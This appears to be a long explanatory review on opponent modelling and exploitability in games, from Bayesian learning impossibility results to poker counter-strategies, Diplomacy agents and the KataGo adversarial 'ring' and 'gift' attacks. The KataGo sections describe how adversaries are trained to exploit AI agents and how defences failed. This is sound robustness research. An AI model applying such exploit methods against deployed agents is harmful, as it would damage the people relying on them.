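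A designer can easily satisfy the diversity condition by accident, by deciding to consider every opponent up to some level of complexity. Nachbar's examples of sets that satisfy it include all policies that remember only the last k rounds, all policies a finite automaton can carry out, and all policies a computer program can carry out. The agent's best response will tend to exceed the chosen level of complexity, because the agent has to keep track of all the opponents it is considering.

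Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that this learnability requirement is too strong. For play to converge to an equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every policy they consider possible. With that weaker requirement, learning and consistency are compatible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This is encouraging for agents that want to work together, but less so for an agent facing an adversary, which may not be playing optimally in any sense the agent would recognise.

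Nachbar's theorem also concerns both players at once, so it doesn't rule out one player predicting the other. An adversary with more computing power may well have the agent on its list of possible opponents when the agent doesn't have the adversary on its list. A program that always best responds to its beliefs is especially easy to predict, because anyone with a copy of it and a record of the game so far can calculate its next move, except in the rare rounds when two moves tie.

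### When no belief will do

Nachbar's result depends on which opponents the players consider possible. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) instead assumes that neither player knows the other's exact payoffs. It makes no assumption about which opponents the players consider possible or how they learn.

Their example is matching pennies, in which A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. The players bet treats instead of money. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream; if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a Coke; if A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of crisps. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these treats.

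Suppose that both players can forecast each other well, and that for now they care only about the next round. If A is about to play heads for certain, B will foresee it and play tails. But A will foresee that too, and switch to tails. No pair of definite moves survives this, so at least one player, say B, must be about to randomise. A rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, then B must be indifferent between

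- heads: a 0.127 chance of buying an ice cream and a 0.873 chance of getting crisps
- tails: a 0.127 chance of getting a Coke and a 0.873 chance of buying a milkshake.

For B to be indifferent, its tastes would have to balance its forecast exactly. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so B can have reached only finitely many forecasts. If B's tastes could have been any numbers within some range, the probability that they fit one of those forecasts exactly is zero. B will therefore practically never be indifferent, and somebody's forecast must be wrong.

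Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might follow conditional plans that are predictable without any randomising. Foster and Young show that two good forecasters in a nearly zero-sum game can't both expect to win much, and that each can secure roughly the game's value by randomising. If one of them became predictable, the other could win more than this allows. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires their payoffs to satisfy an equation that holds with probability zero.

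The theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the available moves. Each payoff is then changed once, before play, by a small random amount, and each player sees only its own payoffs. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, then with probability 1 at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and play fails to come close to equilibrium. According to Foster and Young's published abstract, the prediction errors are substantial and occur a positive fraction of the time. A corollary shows that the same failure has a positive probability in any finite game whose payoffs are changed by normally distributed amounts.

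Much of this depends on perfect rationality. A player who didn't mind losing a thousandth of a point could randomise without being exactly indifferent between moves, and the last step of the proof would no longer apply. Nachbar's 2005 theorem still holds for players who optimise only approximately and may randomise. Foster and Young also prove only that at least one player fails to predict, and that player need not be losing. They point out that in matching pennies, players who respond to a simple tally of past moves have long-run averages that look like equilibrium play, even though neither player ever predicts the other properly.

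### A list that contains its own best responders

A small, carefully chosen set of policies can contain the best responses to beliefs about which of its policies an opponent is using. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in their set cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. The best plan against an opponent using one of these policies is to cooperate until the opponent seems close enough to defecting, then defect first, and this plan is also in the set. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response.

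Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to cover a much larger set. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't calculate. This one takes a program, an input and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, which can create a version of the liar paradox. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time. The probability is then exactly p, which is one half here, so the random answer is allowed. The evil twin creates the same problem, and randomising solves it in the same way.

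The hypothesis set then consists of every environment, opponents included, that a program with access to the oracle can generate. It contains all ordinary computable opponents. The agent's own forecast, which is a weighted average over the whole set, is also something that such a program can produce. What remains is to show that the best response is in the set too. To choose between actions a and b, whose long-run values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

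(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than a half. If a is better, the answer is yes, and if b is better, it is no. If they are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal. The best response is therefore itself a program that consults the oracle, and belongs to the set. An agent with this hypothesis set has a grain of truth even when it meets others exactly like itself.

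This is consistent with the impossibility theorems. The set can't satisfy all of Nachbar's conditions, and it presumably fails the one that requires non-randomising versions of randomising policies. Leike and colleagues note that non-randomising best responses exist, but that programs with the oracle typically can't compute them. Also, when they apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, they assume the players know the game, whereas Foster and Young's players don't know each other's payoffs.

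Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that the 2016 article did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly. Leike and Taylor worked on both papers. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over such a set converge to an approximate equilibrium when they play a known game repeatedly. They also use the oracle to build an agent that predicts its own future actions along with everything else, and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

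### What it would take to run such an agent

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, because no program computes one. Leike and colleagues offer only a "limit computable" oracle, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settle on the right one but can't tell when they have settled. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage k, it fills in rough answers to the first k questions, runs the programs they concern for k steps to look for contradictions, and changes earlier answers if it gets stuck. At stage 10, the search space contains about 10^30 possible tables of answers to ten questions.

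Even with unlimited computation, an agent might take a long time to learn to predict an opponent. A common choice of prior, which Leike and colleagues suggest, halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. An adversary whose program takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a probability of about 2^−1000, which limits the agent's total forecasting error to about 693 nats. In rock-paper-scissors, guessing at random against an opponent whose moves follow a definite rule adds 1.1 nats of error each round. The agent could therefore do no better than guess for some 630 rounds without exceeding the limit. It may learn much sooner if simpler hypotheses come close to the truth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

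An agent that also has to learn the rules of the game can do badly even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the other always plays heads. The second agent wins when the coins differ, so it wins one round in three. It could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but it doesn't try because its prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from heads will bring a reward of 0 for ever. Its forecasts of its own results are accurate, so it never sees evidence against this belief.

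Thompson sampling gets around the problem by making the agent experiment. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues show that agents of this kind converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know its rules. The result concerns the long run, and experiments can be harmful before then. In a game where a single wrong move does permanent damage, the agent may make that move before it learns to avoid it.

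### Why "something else" is not a plan

A designer might settle for an ordinary list of opponent types and assign a small probability to "something else". But updating that probability requires specifying how likely each move would be if the opponent were "something else".

Suppose the agent gives "something else" a prior of 1% and treats every possible sequence of moves as equally likely under it. Each move then has a probability of one third in every round, whatever came before, so "something else" makes the same forecasts as "random". Nachbar points out this equivalence for a game with two moves. An agent with this catch-all would keep playing paper against the scissors player forever.

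The agent can learn from the catch-all only if the catch-all treats some sequences as more likely than others. For example, it could represent an opponent that plays a fixed but unknown mix of moves, with all mixes equally likely at first. If the first ten rounds bring one rock, one paper and eight scissors, the agent will play rock in the eleventh. But the catch-all, which was meant to cover "something else", now assumes that the opponent doesn't adapt. An adversary that can calculate the agent's next move breaks that assumption and can win nearly every round.

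Predicting an opponent is harder still when the agent is unaware of a possible move rather than a policy. Halpern and Rêgo model games with unawareness using one description that contains every move that exists, and others that contain only the moves a particular player is aware of at a particular decision. In their generalised equilibrium, each player does the best it can in the game it believes it is playing. They prove that every such game has an equilibrium of this kind, though it can be bad for a player who is unaware of some moves.

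An agent can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs when the opponent makes a move that had zero probability under every opponent type on its list. Every type then ends up with zero probability, and the results can't be rescaled to sum to one. The agent can at least tell that its model has failed. It gets no such signal from an unmodelled adversary that makes only moves the agent considered possible, so it would need a separate test that can reject every type at once.

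Halpern and Rêgo's "virtual" move doesn't settle what to do either, because the player has to guess both its probability and its payoff. In their opening example, A could get a certain payoff of 1 by ending the game and expected 0 from passing. Suppose A now thinks B will make some unknown move with probability ε, and that this move would be worth v to A. Passing is then worth εv, so A should pass only if v is greater than 1/ε. If ε is 5%, the unknown move would have to be worth more than 20. A has no evidence about either number, and reasonable guesses can support either choice.

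*Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes the grain-of-truth requirement as very strict and suggests infra-Bayesianism as an alternative. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent can have a partial model of its opponent, which specifies some features of the opponent's behaviour and leaves others open without assigning them probabilities. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case among the opponents that fit this model. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that left everything open would play each move with equal probability.

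## How much can an unmodelled opponent win in a two-player contest?

In rock-paper-scissors, we can tell from the rules that an agent that always plays paper can lose at most 1 point a round. Poker, Diplomacy and Go are too large to work out the maximum loss this way, so researchers play an agent against other programs, or train a new program to beat it, and record how much it loses. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since an opponent nobody has found might win more.

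### Poker programs that met the wrong opponent

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built programs that work like the paper player. Each one estimates how a particular opponent plays and then plays the best response. Their game was heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It has about 9.17 × 10^17 states, too many for an exact best response, so they worked in a simplified version that treats hands of similar strength as the same hand. This leaves about 6.45 × 10^9 states. Their method, frequentist best response, has four steps:

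1. Watch the target program play the full game, typically for 5 million hands, though 1 million can be enough.
2. For each action the target takes, find the matching situation in the simplified game and add one to the count for that action.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities. Where the target never reached a situation, assume that it calls, which means matching the other player's bet.
4. Compute the best response to these probabilities in the simplified game.

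The quality of a model depends partly on whom the target plays while being observed. Johanson and colleagues got the best models by having the target play a trivial program that calls and raises with equal probability, because this led it into a wide range of situations. They needed considerably more hands when they watched the target play itself or a near-equilibrium program. Records of ordinary play contain little information about how a player behaves in situations that such play rarely reaches.

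The counter-strategies were trained against seven programs, and each then played all seven and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program. The results below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Program it learned to beat | Result against that program | Worst result against another | Average over all eight | CFR5's result against the same program |
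|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | +137 | −231 | −129 | +36 |
| PsOpti6 | +330 | −97 | −14 | +123 |
| A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 | +93 |
| A80 | +1,048 | −557 | −148 | +41 |
| S1239 | +106 | −89 | +3 | +70 |
| S1399 | +118 | −109 | −11 | +68 |
| S2298 | +33 | −50 | +2 | +17 |

Every counter-strategy won more from its intended opponent than CFR5 did. The counter-strategies lost 42 of the 49 other pairings. CFR5 did not lose to any of the seven original programs and averaged +56.

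Even small differences between opponents reduced a counter-strategy's winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the computation had run. The counter-strategy to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the counter-strategy to S1239.

A60 and A80 were failed attempts to build programs that exploit others, and both are highly exploitable themselves. Yet all six counter-strategies trained on other programs lost to A60. None of the opponents in this tournament was designed to beat the counter-strategies, so being different from the modelled opponent was usually enough to win. Counter-strategies are less at risk in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always plays paper still beats an unmodelled opponent who always plays rock. A likely reason is that a best response in poker is exploitable in a great many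 situations, and almost any other competent player will take advantage of some of them.

The break-even formula from the rock-paper-scissors example gives the share of hands a counter-strategy can play against an unmodelled opponent before CFR5, the safe alternative, does better. Against PsOpti4, the counter-strategy earns 137 − 36 = 101 more than CFR5. Against A80, it earns 41 + 231 = 272 less. The two therefore break even when A80 accounts for 101/373 of the hands, or about 27%. The counter-strategy to A60 gains so much from its weak target that it could meet A80 in about 74% of hands before CFR5 became the better choice. An adversary trained to beat either counter-strategy would presumably win more than A80 does, which would lower both figures.

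Johanson and colleagues also built a program that switches between four of these counter-strategies according to how well each is doing. Its average result against the four opponents it had models of was better than the near-equilibrium program's, but only because it won so much from A80. It did worse than the near-equilibrium program against the other three, and poorly against two competition programs it had no model of. The researchers then designed restricted responses, which win somewhat less but have a smaller possible loss.

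### A superhuman Diplomacy agent

CFR5 was safe against these opponents because its makers had computed an approximate equilibrium. Researchers often use self-play to aim for one in games where computing it directly would take too much computing power. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* to train DORA, an agent for the board game Diplomacy. Players in Diplomacy move units around a map of Europe and all choose their orders at the same time. In the two-player version, one side plays France and the other Austria.

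DORA learned without any human games. In each position, a neural network proposes orders for both sides, and DORA approximates an equilibrium among them. It then tries small changes to those orders, adds any that would do better, and computes the equilibrium again. The networks learn from the results. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a version of the learning method without neural networks or other approximations converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

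Top players of the two-player version played 26 official games against DORA, and could practise against it as much as they liked first. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained exploiters, which are agents trained only to beat one fixed agent. The best exploiter started from copies of DORA's networks and kept training while DORA stayed the same. It won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. A simpler exploiter, which treated DORA as a black box, won 77.0% of its games against DORA without the extra search.

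An even match would be 50%, so DORA's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points out of a possible 50. Bakhtin and colleagues don't find this surprising. To be hard to exploit, an agent has to choose between its moves with exactly the right probabilities, but an exploiter doesn't. If DORA defends one border slightly too often, the exploiter can attack the other every time. The convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover the approximations that made DORA practical to train.

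### Attacks on KataGo

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make a particular opponent fail. Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 by attacking simulated humanoids that had learned a two-player zero-sum game by self-play. The humanoids played below human level, so stronger agents might still resist such attacks.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. This is a different team from the one that compared people and language models at rock-paper-scissors. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches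 before each move.

The adversary's network started with random weights and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the positions where it was the adversary's turn. When a program that learns by self-play searches, it normally assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It could query that network on any position but could not see the weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved, and then versions that searched more.

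The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo didn't search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that stopped it from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this patched version and got a different attack. The new adversary coaxes KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often realised that it was losing only one move before the capture. The attack also worked against KataGo without the patch:

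| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps KataGo, but it becomes impractical: at 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary did no better when given more than 600 visits, which suggests that it doesn't win by looking further ahead. It also doesn't win by playing Go well, since it loses to human amateurs.

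Training the second adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, around 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but carrying out the attack takes much less. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used ring attacks against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

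The adversary itself did not transfer as well. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained on. Its search still modelled the opponent as moving like KataGo, so it had the same kind of problem as the poker counter-strategies. Even so, it would have lost nearly every game on skill at Go alone, and a person who understood its plan could adapt that plan to each program.

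### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because an attacker who knows about a defence will look for a way around it.

KataGo's developers had already introduced the first. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and they later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues then retrained that adversary, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work, reports that a ring attack beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The developers added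 positions from this attack to the training, but Tseng and colleagues found another attack that beat the May 2024 network.

They also found an attack that didn't involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It could normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was less effective against deeper search.

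For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still beat it in many games, with 26% as much training computation as KataGo. A separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

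The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of evaluating groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won far more often.

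| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained ring attack at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the transformer program is weaker than KataGo and the attackers had different amounts of training. The first two defences did increase the resources needed for an attack. All three programs still made mistakes that a person could easily avoid, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

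The KataGo project has since released its own transformer networks, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go-analysis service that had adopted them. These networks are stronger players, but the result for Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason not to assume they are safe from ring attacks. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses how Go programs still struggle with circular groups.

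### Why self-play leaves gaps

DORA and KataGo both learned by playing against themselves, so their losses did not come from expecting opponents to play like people. An agent can be exposed in this way whenever its training covers too narrow a range of opponents, and training on records of people is one way that can happen.

A KataGo developer explains the ring attack in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Go produces a great variety of fights in which two groups race to capture each other. Self-play explores the ordinary ones fairly well, but rings are rare, so the network trains on too few of them, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over well enough. Ring fights also vary widely in the size of the ring, what is inside it and how many empty points surround each group, and an adversary tends to stop searching once it finds one or two kinds that work. This would explain why KataGo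 could learn to resist one attack and remain vulnerable to a close variant.

The gift attack seems to have a similar cause. The repetition rule almost never affects which move is best, and the developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. An opponent identical to KataGo would rarely have reason to steer the game towards such a position.

KataGo misjudged who was winning, and probably would have done so even if it had perfectly predicted the adversary's next few moves. An accurate opponent model is not enough if the agent can't tell which of the predicted positions are dangerous.

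With convolutional networks ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though their experiments don't exclude a weakness of deep learning in general. Evidence from other games supports the idea that the range of opponents matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of training agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. An agent trained only in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained in two-player mode, including those that had faced a growing collection of opponents. Even so, an exploiter eventually won more than half of its games against every agent. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

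Self-play does better in some games. *GARIP* (2026) tests a change to self-play that keeps the agent close to a running average of its earlier policies. The change made agents harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycles through strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. In a game without such cycles, ordinary self-play produced the hardest agent to exploit. A newly trained exploiter won only 25% of its games against it, though one trained for longer might have won more.

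As in Leduc poker, ordinary results can hide such differences. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of agents for a digital card game, found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart when each played an opponent trained to beat it. The study trained only one such opponent per agent, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

None of the two-player experiments described here attacked an agent that had learned from people, so they apply to such agents only by analogy. Human records might have some advantages as training data, because people differ from one another more than copies of one program do, and amateurs can handle the ring positions that KataGo gets wrong. But nobody in those records was trying to beat an agent that would later learn from them. The poker counter-strategies may be the closest comparison, because each learned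 from records of another player's games and did well only against opponents who played similarly.

### Practice against a frozen victim

The exploiters in these experiments could play as many games as they needed against a victim that never changed, and a real opponent may lack both advantages. Frequentist best response needs at least a million hands of poker. At 200 hands an hour, that would take a person 5,000 hours, and the target might refuse to keep playing long before then. DORA's human opponents also had unlimited practice games and still lost, presumably because a person can't play or analyse nearly as many games as a training program can.

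An adversary that can run a copy of its victim can practise against it without the victim's cooperation. KataGo is free to download, and some commercial programs run on the buyer's own computer. A program available only through an online service is harder to study, since the owner can limit the number of games or notice unusual play. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on a public program and use it against a private one. The results against FineArt, which is not open source, show that this can work when the programs share a weakness.

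Training an exploiter isn't always necessary. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game situations in which an agent does badly. It is faster than training an adversary and doesn't depend on how the agent works internally. An attacker would still have to steer a real game into one of those situations, which may be difficult.

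Ordinary use can leave a serious weakness undiscovered. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts had played against it and analysed games with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they trained their adversaries. Once the games were public, people could learn the ring attack from them. The first attacker may need thousands of chip-days of computation, but later attackers may need only a description of the attack. An agent that meets few capable adversaries at first could then quickly meet many, and every deployed copy would have the same weakness.

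The assumption of a frozen victim matters more, because updating the victim can take little computation. After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues had to train the adversary for about 1,150 more chip-days before it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues spent 18 times as much computation on attack as on defence.

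Tseng and colleagues suggest that future systems could update their defences while an adversary is still learning to exploit them. That could make attacks unprofitable in games with small stakes and many rounds, because the attacker would have to keep developing new ones. It would not help an agent whose first loss could be very large, such as a program that can commit most of its owner's money in a single deal.

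## What happens to a human-trained agent among many non-human players?

An equilibrium policy protects an agent in a two-player zero-sum game, but this protection disappears when a third player joins. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player loses 2 points and the others gain 1 each. If all three match, nobody gains or loses points. The game is still zero-sum. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and each player averages 0 points.

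Now suppose two of the players share a secret list of random choices, so that they always match each other. Whatever the third player does, it differs from them half of the time and loses an average of 1 point a round. Random play still limits its average loss to that amount, but no longer guarantees the equilibrium score of 0.

The third player can also lose when nobody is working against it. Everyone always showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone always showing tails. If a player who has learned to show heads in one group joins two players who always show tails, it loses 2 points a round, even though each of the three is playing its part in one of these equilibria.

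### Orders that have to match

Both problems arise in the full version of Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres and a player who controls 18 wins. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they communicate only through their orders. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water or support a nearby unit, including another player's.

Support works only if it exactly matches the order it is meant to help. Suppose France and Germany would both gain by taking a province from a third player. Either could attack while the other supports. If both order support, neither army moves, and if both attack, they block each other. Either arrangement is stable once both players expect it, but the rules don't favour one over the other.

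If nobody wins outright, researchers usually score a player by squaring its number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the players' squared counts. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### SearchBot and its picture of the other players

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built a human-data agent called SearchBot. They first trained a neural network, the "blueprint", on 46,148 online games to imitate players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot then does the following:

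1. It lists the sets of orders that the blueprint considers most likely for each player, usually five sets for every unit the player has.
2. It estimates where different combinations would lead by letting the blueprint play for everyone over the next two or three rounds of movement, and then predicting the final scores.
3. It approximates an equilibrium among the listed orders with regret matching, a method that simulates the turn many times and shifts each player towards orders that would have done better.
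4. It plays its own part of the result.

Regret matching converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a few other special cases, which don't include seven-player Diplomacy. SearchBot still did well against people, averaging 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website and ranking 17th of 901 players.

SearchBot relies on its model of people both to list the orders it considers and to predict what follows. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with five units has roughly 12 million combinations. SearchBot considers about 25 of them. If another player chooses a combination that people would hardly ever choose, SearchBot probably hasn't planned for it.

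A related agent, BRBot, relies on the blueprint even more, because it assumes that the other players will follow it this turn as well and plays the best response. One BRBot among six copies of the blueprint scored 69.3%, while SearchBot scored 52.7%. Among six SearchBots, BRBot scored 11.1%. Like the poker counter-strategies, it gained most when its model of the other players was right, but did worse than average when they behaved differently.

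### One agent among six copies of another

Bakhtin and colleagues, whose DORA agent beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, also trained a seven-player version without any human games. They tested it by placing one agent among six copies of another. They also tested HumanDNVI-NPU (the "human-started agent" in the table), which started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

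| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored almost nothing. One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored somewhat below average, but still ten times as much as the lone SearchBot. Weak play doesn't fully explain SearchBot's result, because the human-started agent, which was far stronger than SearchBot, also did very badly among DORAs.

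The human-started agent's low score among non-human players may not be due to learning from people, because DORA agents also scored low among agents from a different run of the same training. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA with the same method and a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. One agent from the first run scored 7.5% among six from the second. One from the second run scored 3.2% among six from the first, the same as the human-started agent.

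Neither DORA agent had learned from human games, so their scores can't be the result of wrongly expecting the other players to act like people. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run settled into a different equilibrium, with its own conventions about who attacks, who supports and where. An outsider's orders wouldn't match those conventions, even if it had learned by the same method. Each network may also misjudge positions that rarely arose in its own training, as KataGo misjudged rings. The scores are consistent with either explanation, and both may be partly right.

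In either case, a human-data agent is in danger because it meets unfamiliar play, and training on human data is only one reason that play might be unfamiliar. SearchBot's 1.1% is lower than the second DORA's 3.2%, but SearchBot is a weaker agent, so its human data may not explain any of the difference.

The other players also don't need to be hostile. The DORA agents learned to maximise their own scores in games against themselves, and were not trained to beat SearchBot. They would presumably act the same way towards any player whose orders did not fit theirs.

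### Six copies are an unusual group

Six copies of one agent can coordinate without communicating because they evaluate every position with the same networks. They randomise separately, so they could in principle end up in different equilibria. But Gray and colleagues found that when several copies of SearchBot's search ran independently, their results fitted together about as well as those of a single run. The copies have no agreement to attack the seventh player, but that player will tend to lose territory if copies usually succeed in supporting each other and support between a copy and the seventh player usually fails.

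A person or program entering a real market would rarely face six identical agents that had learned together, though it could happen if most participants used the same commercial model. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that a one-against-six test measures whether a newcomer can succeed in a uniform population. To measure how well an agent copes with a variety of other agents, they fill all seven seats at random from a mixed pool.

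The test also covers only the case in which every other player follows the same unfamiliar conventions, so it does not show how many such players it takes to lower SearchBot's score. A single DORA at a table with five people and SearchBot might do little harm, or it might disrupt an alliance that SearchBot needs.

### SearchBot's own exploitability

Gray and colleagues extend exploitability to seven players by giving six of them the same policy and measuring how much the seventh can gain by playing a best response. For SearchBot, this shows how well six copies resist one such opponent. It does not measure how one SearchBot would do among six opponents, which is more relevant to an agent entering an unfamiliar group.

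SearchBot takes at least a minute to choose its orders, which made it too slow to train an exploiter against. Gray and colleagues trained a faster network to imitate SearchBot, then trained an exploiter against six copies of the imitation. The exploiter scored at least 42%, compared with at least 54% for an exploiter trained the same way against six copies of the blueprint. Because the imitation plays worse than SearchBot, they believe SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable.

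They also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. The experts played 35 games against each of three agents, always with one person at a table of six copies:

| Six copies of | Experts' average score |
|---|---|
| DipNet, an earlier agent that imitates people | 39.1% |
| The blueprint | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans can't exploit SearchBot, but the two experts had only five games for each starting country, and a training program would play far more. The later human-started agent scored 36.3% in the same seat, although it wasn't trained to target SearchBot. SearchBot's exploitability in this sense is therefore at least 36.3 − 14.3 = 22 percentage points, and an agent trained to exploit it might do better.

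### Planning that stays close to human play

An agent that starts from human data can still drift away from human play during self-play. The human-started agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Presumably, it kept adapting to copies of itself and lost some of the conventions it shared with SearchBot. Jacob and colleagues report that the human-started agent predicted only 37.8% of people's orders correctly, while DORA predicted 29.1%.

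An agent that only imitates people predicts them better, but tends to play worse than human experts in complex games. Jacob and colleagues wanted play that was both strong and human-like, so they developed piKL, a method that penalises an agent for departing from human play when it plans its moves during a game. Let τ be the anchor policy, a fixed policy learned by imitating people. Each player in the agent's search then tries to maximise

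U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)].

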